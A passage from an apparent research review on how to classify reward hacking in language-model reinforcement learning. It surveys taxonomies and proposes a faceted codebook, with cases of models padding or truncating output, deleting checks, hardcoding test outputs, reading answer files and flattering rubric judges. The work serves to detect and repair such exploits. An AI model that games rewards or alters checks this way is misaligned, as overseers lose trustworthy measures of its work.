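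These schemes build on one another. Deshpande and colleagues developed TRACE's categories by adding detail to the six classes of Shihab and colleagues, and Quan and colleagues then merged TRACE's subcategories into their own. The fact that two schemes share a category is therefore weak evidence that the category reflects a real division.

### Where categories mix cause, behaviour and effect

When an example fits two classes in a list, it is usually because the classes describe different kinds of thing. In the scheme of Shihab and colleagues, proxy optimisation describes a cause (a score that correlates poorly with the goal), reward tampering describes a behaviour, and objective misalignment, which they define as systematic deviation from the intended behaviour, describes an effect. Their table lists OpenAI's boat race as specification gaming, but it also fits proxy optimisation, because the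 boat optimised a poor proxy, and objective misalignment, because the boat ignored the object of the game.

This affects their counts. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes, and 39.8% of the hacking they found was specification gaming, 31.2% proxy optimisation and 18.7% objective misalignment. These three classes make up about 90% of the instances, and their shares depend partly on which label the experts preferred when several fit. For another 13,091 episodes, the researchers used six automatic detectors, one per class, and flagged an episode when at least three agreed. If the classes were exclusive, a clear instance of one class should trigger only one detector, and this rule would miss it.

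Other schemes mix in different properties:

- **Origin of the example.** Liu and colleagues took their "crafted distractors" and "subtle errors" from an existing benchmark. These names say that someone designed the first kind by hand and that the second occurred naturally. They do not say what is wrong with the answers. Some crafted distractors fail to follow the instruction, which would also make them off-topic.
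- **Quality of the work.** TRACE's subcategories include copied code blocks and tangled control flow. Bad code alone is not exploitation, and many instances would fail the inclusion test for lack of credit or attribution.
- **Hidden processes.** A coder can see whether a written derivation is valid, but not whether the model used it to reach the answer. The representation level often requires that second judgement.
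- **Severity.** Shihab and colleagues attach a range to most classes, such as "high to critical" for reward tampering. If coders use severity to choose the class, nobody can later test whether that class is more severe.

Merging datasets adds another problem, because an example's label can depend on which dataset it came from. The full mapping published by Quan and colleagues shows this. It labels removing the check in Countdown-Code as reward tampering, but weakening an assertion in TRACE, which is much the same action, as evaluation gaming. Superlatives in School of Reward Hacks count as output style gaming, but excessive comments in TRACE count as evaluation gaming, because the mapping puts all of TRACE's solution-quality subcategories in that category. The definition of environment exploitation mentions altered timeout settings, but TRACE files these under test modification, so the mapping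 labels them as evaluation gaming too.

METR's MALT transcripts can carry several labels, but RH-Detect keeps only the first that applies in this order: sabotage, hardcoded solution, bypassed constraints, ignored instructions. It therefore categorizes a run labeled as both sabotage and a hardcoded solution as deception, and loses the information that the run hardcoded a solution.

These choices affect results that appear to be about behaviour. The four stronger detectors that Quan and colleagues tested with full coverage were 98% to nearly 100% accurate on reward tampering. But all 334 transcripts in that category, half of them honest, come from Countdown-Code, where one model played one game. The accuracy may reflect how easy a deleted check is to spot there, so it does not show that detectors recognise tampering in general.

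### Building from theory and from cases

Researchers can derive categories from a theory and then look for cases, or group cases and then name the groups. Wang and colleagues started from their account of rewards as compression and derived places where a policy could exploit the detail lost in compression. Quan and colleagues instead grouped the behaviours in the datasets they had.

Categories derived from theory can cover cases that nobody has reported, but they may require distinctions that coders cannot observe. Categories built from collected cases always have examples, but they have the same gaps as the collection. RH-Detect, for instance, has no subcategory for a policy that runs to the length limit to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. TRACE combines the two approaches by writing the taxonomy first and then prompting a model to generate trajectories for each type. Its examples therefore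 show that a model can write a trajectory of each type, but not that the type occurs in training.

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, propose alternating between the two routes. They had surveyed 73 papers that presented new taxonomies and judged that 24 relied on the authors' intuition. Their definition of a taxonomy is

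T = {D_1, …, D_n}, with D_i = {C_i1, …, C_ik_i} and k_i ≥ 2.

Each D_i is a dimension, and each C_ij is one of its possible characteristics. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For example, their first taxonomy of mobile applications had two dimensions: whether the user interacts in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. Mobile television is real-time and one-way. A dimension is the same as a facet, so their definition describes a set of facets rather than a tree.

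The method begins with a meta-characteristic, a general property from which every dimension must follow. It should reflect the taxonomy's purpose. If engineers want to know which repair would stop an exploit, a suitable meta-characteristic is how the behaviour obtains credit from the reward design. The model's country of origin would then be irrelevant, even if it separated the cases well.

Researchers next choose their stopping conditions, and then repeat a cycle. In each round they either group some new cases and name what distinguishes them, or propose a dimension from theory and look for cases that fit it. Nickerson and colleagues suggest starting with cases if there is plenty of data but little understanding, and with theory in the opposite situation. They list eight objective conditions for stopping, which fall into three groups:

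- **Coverage:** the researchers have examined all objects or a representative sample, and every characteristic has at least one object.
- **Stability:** in the last round, they added no dimension or characteristic, merged or split none, and merged or split no objects.
- **No duplication:** no dimension repeats another, no characteristic repeats within a dimension, and no combination of characteristics appears twice.

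There are also five subjective conditions. The taxonomy should be concise, robust enough to separate the objects, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. The suggested range for conciseness is five to nine dimensions.

Nobody can currently meet the demand for a representative sample of reward exploitation, because reporting is so selective. Researchers can meet the stability conditions for the cases they have, but should expect to revise the scheme as new sources appear. They should also publish the meta-characteristic, the cases examined in each round and the reason for stopping. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that researchers had applied the method inconsistently and often without showing how.

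### What orthogonal defect classification did

Software engineers at IBM faced a similar problem with bugs. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) wanted to use defect counts to find which part of a development process had gone wrong while there was still time to correct it. They rejected the obvious approach of asking programmers where each defect had entered the process, because the answers would be opinions, which vary between people and make sense only within one company's process.

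The programmer who corrected a defect recorded what the correction was, choosing from eight defect types. An assignment defect needs a change to a few lines, such as a wrong starting value. A function defect affects a significant capability and needs a formal design change. The other types are interface, checking, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. The programmer also recorded whether something was missing or incorrect. These answers are fairly reliable because the programmer has just made the correction.

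A separate table linked each defect type to a stage of development. A function defect, for example, is linked to high-level design regardless of when a tester finds it. The classification had a second attribute, the trigger, which is the condition that exposed the defect. It kept measures of effect, such as severity on a scale from 1 to 4, separate from type and trigger.

In one pilot, the team applied the scheme to a component with a troubled history. In the final period, when the number of defects almost doubled, function defects rose to nearly half of the total. That pattern suggests reviewing the design, whereas a simple count would suggest more testing. Because the engineers already knew that the project had gone badly, the pilot is stronger evidence that the scheme can explain a known failure than that it would have predicted one.

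Two of these ideas apply to reward exploitation. Coders should answer separate questions about causes and keep effects out of those questions. They should also define a flaw in the reward design by the change that would remove the undeserved credit. The second idea is harder to use here than at IBM because most coders read about exploits that nobody has repaired or whose repair the developer has not described. They have to infer the repair and should mark the answer as potential unless someone has tested the repair.

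### One tree or several facets

A tree of categories gives each case one place and one name, which makes cases easy to count and discuss. Coders who are unsure of a subcategory can stop at the group above it. But a tree works only if each case has one natural place.

TRACE (Deshpande et al.) provides evidence that a single case often fits more than one category. It reports that about 39% of its instances contain several hack types, most often a modified test together with code written for particular test cases. The dataset has 517 trajectories, of which 249 are benign. If the 39% is of all 517 trajectories, about 202 of the 268 with exploits contain several types. If it is of only those 268, about 105 do. Either count is high, given that the prompt that generated each trajectory named only one type.

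A trajectory can receive several labels for two reasons. The first is that the agent may do two things, such as weakening an assertion and then hardcoding an output. Counting these actions as separate cases would remove the overlap, but improving the categories would not. The second is that one action may fit several definitions. For example, replacing a test function with one that always succeeds is direct overwriting, assertion weakening and test mocking under TRACE's definitions. In this case, the definitions need revising.

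Facets help with a third kind of overlap, in which the labels answer different questions. TRACE adds a second question by also dividing its groups into syntactic hacks, which exploit the mechanics of an evaluation, and semantic hacks, which subvert its intent. Adding such a question to a tree multiplies the branches, while adding it as a facet requires only one more short list.

Faceted coding takes more work because coders make several judgements about each case instead of one, and researchers have to check agreement on every facet. Many combinations of facets will also be too rare to analyse. A reasonable compromise is to code the facets and then name the combinations that recur. Researchers can use these named combinations as the categories for counting and ranking.

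### Five facets for reward exploitation

The following set is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a whole. It takes the idea of a target from Wang and colleagues and from Deshpande and colleagues, and the repair rule from Chillarege and colleagues. It follows Quan and colleagues in recording how each behaviour arose.

**Target** is the part of the reward design that the policy exploits. It is a measure of the output's form, such as length or word counts; a judge, including reward models and rubrics; or a checker with its environment.

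**Action** is what the policy does to gain credit:

- *Inflate:* produce more of something the score counts, without advancing the task.
- *Omit:* leave out required work.
- *Misstate:* present something false or unsupported as true.
- *Appeal:* please or instruct the scorer, for example with flattery.
- *Fit:* tailor the output to particular tests.
- *Fetch:* take an answer from a source that the task rules out.
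- *Alter:* change the scorer or something it depends on.

**Flaw exploited** is the weakness that a repair would have to remove:

- *Wrong measure:* the score counts something that only correlates with the goal.
- *Gap:* nothing in the reward design examines a requirement.
- *Misjudgement:* a scorer should assess the right property but gets it wrong.
- *Open access:* the policy can reach answers, tests or the scorer.
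- *Handling rule:* the treatment of unfinished or invalid outputs gives an advantage. An agent that pauses Tetris for ever to avoid losing exploits such a rule.

**Visibility** is where a reader could first recognise the behaviour: in the final output, in the reasoning or the log of actions, or only by comparing the transcript with outside evidence. In one RH-Detect example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. The guesses look honest, but the log shows that the agent read the file.

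**Origin** is spontaneous, encouraged or instructed. An exploit is encouraged if prompts or examples make it more attractive without asking for it, as when Vaid showed agents accepted cheats.

| Facet | Letter | Court case | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Form | Judge | Checker |
| Action | Inflate | Misstate | Alter |
| Flaw | Wrong measure | Misjudgement | Open access |
| Visibility | Output | Outside evidence | Output |
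| Origin | Instructed | Instructed | Spontaneous |

The court case example now belongs to one category, although the type of flaw still depends on the reward design. A reward model scores the whole answer, so favouring an answer with an invented source is a misjudgement. If a judge applied a rubric with no criterion for citations, the same answer would exploit a gap, and the fix would be to add that criterion.

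The five facets have 21 answers in all, which can form 3 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 945 combinations. A tree that made the same distinctions would need a leaf for each combination. Most combinations will never occur, because answers to different facets are correlated even though the facets are defined separately. Open access, for instance, will mostly occur with checkers. These correlations do no harm as long as coders do not infer one answer from another.

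Coders also use the facets to decide when two behaviours form one pattern and so count as one case. The behaviours must share a target, an action and a flaw. For example, if a policy invents both court decisions and statutes, coders record one case.

### A complete codebook entry

Coders disagree mostly about cases at the boundary between two answers, so short definitions are not enough for consistent coding. Each answer needs an entry that covers what belongs there and where the neighbouring cases go. The entry for *alter* could read as follows.

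| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The policy changes the scorer, or something the scorer depends on, and the change raises the reward or prevents a loss. |
| Include | Editing, deleting or replacing tests or grading code. Changing time limits, stored results or settings that affect the score. Suppressing errors so that a failure counts as a pass. |
| Exclude | Changes the task requested, such as correcting an outdated test. Reading a test's answers and using them without changing the test (*fetch*). Writing a solution that recognises test inputs (*fit*). Influencing a judge through the text of the answer (*appeal*). |
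| Evidence | A comparison of the files before and after, or a log of the change. If only the model's own account exists, mark the answer "potential". |
| Clear example | In Countdown-Code, the model removes the check that it used the given numbers, and a wrong solution passes. |
| Borderline example | An agent raises a time limit so that a slow program passes. Code this as *alter* if speed was part of the goal. If the limit only stops programs that hang, and the program is otherwise correct, there is no shortfall and no case. |
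| Several actions | If each action earned credit by itself, record separate cases. If they worked only together, code the one that produced the credit most directly. |

The borderline example resembles a case in TRACE where an assistant manipulates a timeout instead of optimising the code. Speed was part of the goal in the user's request, so the action is *alter*. The entry also puts the deleted check in Countdown-Code and a weakened assertion in TRACE under the same answer, whereas RH-Detect separates them.

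Researchers should not measure agreement between coders on cases that appear as examples in the codebook, because coders may recognise them and repeat the printed answer.

### When to split, merge or add a category

Researchers should split a category if its members behave differently in a way that matters and coders can tell them apart. Liu and colleagues' category of sycophantic hacking includes answers that favour the user's preferred outcome, answers that give way to legal disclaimers, and answers stripped of appropriate caveats. The average for this category hides a severe weakness in one reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2. The model preferred the sound answer in 65% of all pairs, but the rate was 99% for disclaimers, 74% for user-aligned reasoning and only 21% for missing caveats, with 70 pairs of each.

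Another reward model, the smaller InternLM2, did best of the three on missing caveats, at 74%, and worst on user-aligned reasoning, at 51%. So the subcategories do not simply run from easy to hard. The benchmark suits this comparison because its reviewers required each flawed answer to contain mainly one pattern and to match the sound answer in length and style. But the answers were written deliberately to contain these flaws, so the results show which flaws a reward model would tolerate, not which ones a policy would learn to produce.

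Merging two categories makes sense if they lead to the same repair and coders confuse them. Chillarege and colleagues allow it when defect types point to the same stage of development and nobody needs the extra detail. TRACE distinguishes solutions that look up expected outputs in a table, recognise test inputs through a chain of conditions, or match them by pattern. In all three, the policy fits its output to visible tests, and the first repair to try is testing on hidden inputs, so one category is enough unless a study concerns how the exploits are programmed. It is best to merge categories during analysis and keep the original codes in the data, because restoring a lost distinction means coding every case again.

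A new category should be added only once several cases need it. The IBM scheme began with five types (function, initialisation, checking, assignment and documentation) and grew to eight as it moved from a first trial to production software. The software in the first trial ran one step at a time, so it could not have timing defects. Later projects ran processes concurrently and needed a type for timing defects, but the meanings of function and assignment stayed the same throughout.

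When a case of reward exploitation fits no existing category, coders can label it "other" and add a written description. A pattern can become a new category once it appears in, say, three cases from different models or reward designs. The number is a convention, but requiring different sources prevents one long training run from creating a category by itself. If "other" fills up with cases that have nothing in common, the existing definitions are probably too narrow, and a new category would not help.

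Any of these changes can alter how coders understand the remaining answers. Researchers should number each version of the codebook, record that number with every coded case, and recode at least the cases near the changed boundary. The stopping conditions of Nickerson and colleagues also require at least one more round with new cases after a change. Researchers who plan to test whether the categories predict exploitation elsewhere need to settle on a version before they look at the results. Otherwise they could keep splitting and merging categories to fit the results.

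## Coding exploits of length, repetition and truncation

Measures of an output's form are the easiest targets for coders to check, because a program can count tokens or look for a tag without assessing the answer. Interpreting a change in form is harder. Reasoning models often write more as they improve, so longer responses can reflect better reasoning, but they can also result from an exploit or the training settings. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, concluded that length is a consequence of better performance, not its cause. They warned that rewarding length directly may produce reward hacking without improving reasoning.

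### Repetition under a length reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics after fine-tuning it on long solutions from a stronger model. Their reward depended on both correctness and length. For a response of L tokens that finishes before the limit M, it is

R = r_M + ½(r_0 − r_M)(1 + cos(πL/M)),

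where r_0 is the reward at zero length and r_M the reward at the limit. Right answers go from +2 down to +1 as length grows, and wrong answers go from −10 up to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. (The paper's appendix prints the formula with the endpoints swapped. The version here follows the values the researchers state.) With their limit of 14,336 tokens, the rewards are as follows.

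| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The researchers wanted the model to be brief when it could solve a problem and to think longer when it could not. However, the reward rises with length for wrong answers ten times as fast as it falls for right ones. If extra text leaves the probability p of a right answer unchanged, adding text raises the expected reward whenever 10(1 − p) > p, or p is below about 91%, as long as the response stops before the limit. The fine-tuned model solved about 50% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, so padding would have raised the expected reward on many problems.

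Yeo and colleagues observed that, with enough training, the model started to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating text instead of learning to solve them. It also made less use of "alternatively", a word they had counted as a sign that it was trying another approach. The pressure towards longer responses was greatest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

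One remedy for repetition was an n-gram penalty, where an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. A program slides a 40-token window along the response. Whenever the same 40 tokens have occurred earlier, it sets the penalty for every token in the window to −0.05. A token in several overlapping windows is penalized only once. If the model copies a 200-token passage once, the copied tokens receive −10 in total, which equals the lowest possible reward for a wrong answer. The program also detects a short phrase that loops many times, because the 40-token windows soon recur. It misses a single repetition of 39 tokens or fewer and any passage that the model rewords.

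The penalty worked best when it applied mainly to the repeated tokens. Yeo and colleagues controlled this with a discount factor, which determines how much a reward at one token counts for the tokens before it. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty counts 37% as much for a token 100 places earlier. Models trained with factors of 1, 0.999 and 0.99 for the penalty solved 55.7%, 58.0% and 57.8% of MATH-500. These differences are small. Training with the penalty also gave shorter responses and better test results than training without it, so the repeated text had not been helping the model to find answers.

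A minimum length creates a similar opportunity. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about charts. Their basic reward gave one point for a response within a set range of lengths, one for the right format and one for the right answer. The length term counted only tokens, so filler characters would earn the point as easily as reasoning, and a response with the wrong answer could still earn two of the three points.

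Training on these three terms raised accuracy on ChartQA, a set of chart questions, from 73.1% to 76.7%. It lowered accuracy on ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no chart questions, from 69.2% to 58.6%. The drop is a reason to inspect the responses for padding, but it does not show that padding was the cause. Accuracy on ChartFC reached 77.6% when Sinha and colleagues added rewards for identifying the chart type, reconstructing the data table and following a reference line of reasoning.

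### Running past the limit

A simpler length reward failed faster. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced a design they attribute to Chen and colleagues:

R = L/M + C,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Response length surged, and by step 54 the limit cut off 52.9% of responses. Accuracy fell sharply, because many truncated responses contained no final answer.

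The formula explains the surge. With the 3,072-token limit that Xin and colleagues used in their main experiments, four failed rollouts for a hard question might have lengths of 768, 1,536, 2,304 and 3,072 tokens. If the length term also applies to truncated responses, the rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update most strongly reinforces the one response that never reached an answer. A right answer always earns more than 1, so the problem is worst on questions that the policy rarely solves. This is a clear case of exploitation, because the length term rewards extra text whether or not it brings the response closer to an answer.

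Xin and colleagues replaced the linear term with one that rises to a peak and then falls. If x is the share of the limit that the response uses and p is the position of the peak, the length reward is

- 1 − (1 − x/p)² up to the peak, and
- 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² beyond it.

With p at 0.5, a response of 1,536 tokens earns 1 and a response at the limit earns −1. This setting kept truncation low. With the peak at the limit itself, length again climbed quickly and truncation returned.

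They combined this term with a format reward and left out correctness to test whether a model could improve without known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did improve, averaging 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% after training on correctness. Some padding remained. In a problem about dog walkers, the model got x = 0, which the question had ruled out, and then worked through the same equation repeatedly. Each repetition would have raised the reward up to the peak.

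### When training ignores truncated rollouts

Even without a length reward, a length limit may penalize sound reasoning, because a truncated response that gets zero might have reached the right answer with more room. Some engineers therefore mask truncated rollouts by setting their advantage to zero. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares training without a mask to training with two kinds of mask. One keeps the truncated rollouts' zero rewards in the group's mean and standard deviation, and the other leaves them out.

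Suppose one of four rollouts is right, two are wrong and one is truncated. Leaving out the truncated rollout gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Treatment of the truncated rollout | Right | Each wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask, kept in the group statistics | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Mask, left out of the group statistics | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

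Under either mask, a rollout is penalised less for running over the length limit than for giving a wrong answer, but the masks differ in how much they favour finishing. Without a mask, the three finished rollouts have an average advantage of +0.19 and the truncated one has −0.58, a gap of 0.77. With the first mask, the gap shrinks to 0.19. With the second, the finished rollouts average zero, the same as the truncated one, so the update does not favour finishing overall. If this reasoning is right, truncation should fall most without a mask and least with the second mask.

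The experiment produced that order. He and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per question. Truncation fell without a mask, rose steadily with the second mask, and was in between with the first. Under the second mask, accuracy rose among finished responses, but overall training accuracy fell. The researchers wrote that this appeared to be a form of reward hacking.

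Avoiding wrong answers would explain part of the pattern. If 60 of 100 rollouts finish and 36 of those are right, accuracy is 60% among finished rollouts and 36% overall. If ten of the wrong rollouts run past the length limit instead, accuracy among finished rollouts rises to 72%, but overall accuracy stays at 36%. In the actual run, overall accuracy fell, so the policy was probably also running past the limit on questions it could have answered correctly. Responses may simply have grown because the mask had removed the pressure to finish.

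The masked training produced no gain in accuracy when tested with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which truncates few responses. The rise in accuracy among finished responses therefore probably did not come from better reasoning. He et al. suggest that more truncation may also have hurt learning by leaving fewer usable rollouts in each update. The run probably includes some exploitation, but their results do not show how much.

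Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, deliberately used a mask to let coding models write longer solutions. Their mask keeps truncated rollouts in the group statistics, so each wrong answer in the example has an advantage of −0.58 instead of −0.71. It also masks only a random share of the truncated rollouts. If that share is 30%, the truncated rollout in the example has an average advantage of −0.40, so the model is still penalized for exceeding the length limit.

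The mask never applies if the last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before them. This rules out some padding, but if the program compares the two blocks exactly, it detects only loops whose length divides evenly into 128, so it would miss a ten-token loop.

Li and colleagues found that masking a larger share of truncated rollouts made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. Masking 30% of them produced growth comparable to masking all of them. When every truncated rollout was masked, performance rose early and then fell rapidly, while training with their partial mask was more stable and ended with higher performance.

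The smaller of their two main models, trained with the partial mask, scored 23.3% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 24.0% with twice that limit. A model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 20.4% at both limits. The two methods also set the sampling temperature differently, so the mask may not account for the whole difference.

Responses grew longer in these results, but Li and colleagues do not describe this as exploitation. With the partial mask, the models wrote more and solved more problems, so there was no shortfall, which a case of exploitation requires. The decline under full masking looks more suspicious, but it would appear whether the policy's responses simply grew too long for the limit or the policy exceeded the limit to avoid being wrong.

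### Answers that become too short

A length reward can also make responses too short. Xin and colleagues moved the peak of their length reward to a tenth of the limit, or about 307 tokens. A response of 1,536 tokens then earned 0.60 for its length instead of 1. Responses shrank throughout training, and performance declined after an initial spike. The reward did not include correctness, so leaving out necessary steps did not lower it. Coders can record this as omitting work to satisfy a measure of form.

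Shorter responses may also be an improvement. In one of the unmasked runs by He and colleagues, about 40% of responses hit the length limit at the start of training. The researchers note that training accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. If the share that finish rises from 60% to 90% while their accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, training accuracy still rises from 36% to 45%.

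This run is not a case of reward exploitation, because the trained model achieved the intended result with less text. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it was about as accurate as the original and used an average of 5,400 tokens instead of 12,500. From the curves for the first 100 steps alone, training seems to have made responses shorter but worse. Overall accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply.

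A penalty on length can balance a reward that encourages long responses. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, rewarded a model for meeting the criteria of a rubric. A longer response can meet more criteria, so they expected the model to exploit the reward with redundant or circular reasoning. They therefore added a term equal to 1 minus the response's length divided by a reference length. On its own, this term would favour the shortest possible response. In combination, meeting a criterion of weight w with n extra tokens pays only if

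γw > δn/L_ref,

where γ and δ are the weights of the rubric and the length term, and L_ref is the reference length. The researchers report that reasoning settled at a stable length. If a judge gives higher marks for verbosity itself, the target is the judge and not a measure of form.

### Format and language artefacts

Some odd formatting can be mistaken for exploitation. Xin and colleagues found that early responses often contained stacks of the command that draws a box around a final answer. Their format reward checked for a box with valid mathematics inside, but it did not cause the stacks, which were present at the start of training and also occurred in the run that rewarded only correctness. The stacks disappeared within 15 steps, so training was removing them.

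A reward for format alone is easy to exploit in principle, since a policy could earn full reward by putting the number 1 in a box for every question. Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such a reward for 100 steps. The share of MATH-500 responses in the right format rose from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. At least 26.2% of the trained model's responses therefore had the right format but a wrong answer. The rise in accuracy suggests that these were ordinary mistakes rather than exploitation of the reward.

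The policy may have stopped learning from the reward before an exploit could develop. If each of eight rollouts independently has a 96.3% chance of passing, all eight pass in about 74% of groups, and the advantages in those groups are zero.

It is less clear whether R1-Zero's language mixing is an exploit. Its reward had no term that favored mixing, so mixing would count as an exploit only if it made right answers more likely while making the reasoning harder to read. When DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, performance on programming tasks fell slightly, which hints that mixing had been useful. But the new reward could also have lowered performance by competing with the reward for correct answers, so coders should mark the pattern as undecided.

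### Separating exploits from optimiser effects

Training settings can change response length even when the reward stays the same. Chen and colleagues saw faster growth when each update used only rollouts from the current policy. Length also grew more with 64 rollouts per question than with 8, and it grew rapidly at a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The starting model also affects length. When Li and colleagues applied the same GRPO training to two generations of Qwen models, responses grew longer in the newer generation but stayed stable or got shorter in the older one.

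The drift penalty may also make responses longer. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first fine-tuning it on long solutions, its responses got shorter and then longer again, but never longer than at the start. As they lengthened, the policy also moved closer to the original model. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty was returning the policy to its earlier behaviour, and that the policy was not learning to reason at greater length.

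Growth in response length that lowers the reward is not an exploit. Before trying the cosine reward, Yeo and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer and did not reward length. Responses still grew until many hit the length limit, and training accuracy fell, at times to nearly zero. Truncated responses received no reward, and their share eventually levelled off, probably because the low reward had begun to discourage further growth.

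The most useful comparisons keep the optimiser's settings fixed and change one part of the reward design. Yeo and colleagues' test of the n-gram penalty comes close to this, although their method also gave the penalty its own discount factor. The runs by He and colleagues differed only in how they treated truncated rollouts, so the differences in length between them are good evidence about that treatment. But removing a restraint on length can have the same effect as creating an incentive to exceed the length limit, so coders need to examine individual responses to tell the two apart.

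### Two coded records

Truncation looks the same in the output under the linear length reward and under the mask, but it needs different fixes. Because the linear reward increases with length, engineers have to change the length term. To fix truncation under the mask, which removes the penalty for a missing answer, they have to change the rule for unfinished responses. Coders record this difference under the flaw facet.

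| Field | Repetition | Masked truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Yeo and colleagues, first-hand | He and colleagues, first-hand |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on long solutions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Reward design | Checker and cosine length reward; −10 at the limit; no repetition penalty | Checker; truncated rollouts masked and left out of the group statistics |
| Training stage | Reinforcement learning, after extended training | Reinforcement learning, first stage, limit of about 8,000 tokens |
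| Behaviour | Repeated text in the reasoning on hard questions | More and more responses reached the limit without an answer |
| Evidence | Researchers' observation; count of "alternatively"; comparison with a penalised run | Truncation and accuracy curves; comparison with two other treatments |
| Rate | Share of rollouts not given | Rising; given only as a curve |
| Origin | Spontaneous | Spontaneous |
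| Intended goal | Right answers, with longer reasoning where it helps; stated | Right answers within the limit; stated |
| Credit | Known | Known: zero advantage instead of a negative one |
| Shortfall | Known | Known |
| Attribution | Known for wrong answers: without the repeated text, they would score lower | Potential |
| Target | Form | Form |
| Action | Inflate | Omit |
| Flaw | Wrong measure | Handling rule |
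| Visibility | Reasoning | Output |

The action in the second record is *omit* because the credit comes from the missing answer, not from the amount of text. To settle its attribution, researchers could let truncated responses from both the masked and unmasked runs continue past the limit, grade the answers, and compare them on the same questions. If the masked policy was exceeding the limit to avoid wrong answers, its continued responses should be correct less often than those from the unmasked run.

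## Coding exploits of judges, reward models and rubrics

A program can detect that an answer repeats itself, but to show that a judge gave a bad answer a good mark, coders need a second grader, usually a stronger model or a human expert. The second grader can also be wrong. Coders must then work out which part of the answer earned the mark. Many of these exploits are called flattery or sycophancy, but those words cover at least four behaviours, which gain credit in different ways and need different fixes.

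| Behaviour | Example | Evidence that it earned credit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising the user | An opening compliment on the question | The mark falls when someone deletes the compliment | Appeal |
| Agreeing with the user | Confirming a wrong diagnosis that a patient suggested | A different wrong diagnosis gets a lower mark | Misstate |
| Praising one's own answer | A closing note that the answer is well structured | The mark falls when someone deletes the note | Appeal, or misstate if the note makes a false factual claim |
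| Writing text that triggers a judge's error | The word "Solution" with nothing after it | The judge marks it correct | Omit |

Padding that earns credit from a length reward is an exploit of form, even if the padding consists of compliments.

### Praise for the user and for the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe Rubicon, an open Qwen model they trained on creative and conversational tasks, with rubrics supplying much of the reward. In early runs on a few skills, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined rollouts with abnormally high rewards, grouped the recurring patterns and wrote a defence rubric for the later stages of training.

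The defence rubric reduces the whole reward to zero if a response contains either of two features, however good the rest of the answer is. The first is opening praise, which counts only if it is in the first sentence and compliments the user's question. "This is a great question" qualifies, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the subject. The second is self-evaluation, which is praise for the response itself anywhere in the text, such as a note calling it comprehensive.

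These definitions would work well in a codebook because they specify what is being praised and include near misses. However, they do not show whether the praise raised the score, since praise may be common in high-scoring rollouts without having affected their scores. To determine that, coders would need to see the same judge rescore the answers with the praise removed. Huang and colleagues report that the defence prevented reward spikes and allowed longer training, but they give no rates for either behaviour.

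Searching among abnormally high rewards is also more likely to find exploits that cause a sudden jump. Under GRPO's normalisation, however, a small gain can matter as much as a large one. If three answers score 7.0 and a fourth scores 7.2 because of a compliment, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 9.

The Chinese company Moonshot adopted similar rules for its model Kimi K2, which judges pairs of its own responses against several rubrics. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), two of the rules are meant to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening compliments to the user or the question. The other forbids any statement of why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, even if the statement isn't self-praise.

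Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may also make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong". Unwarranted confidence that earns a higher mark would be a case, with *misstate* as the action. But the rules alone are not evidence that any of these behaviours occurred, so coders should use them only for definitions.

### Agreement with the user

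A filter can detect compliments without any information about the subject. Sycophantic agreement is harder to detect, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its grader first labels the claim's validity, then rates the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples.

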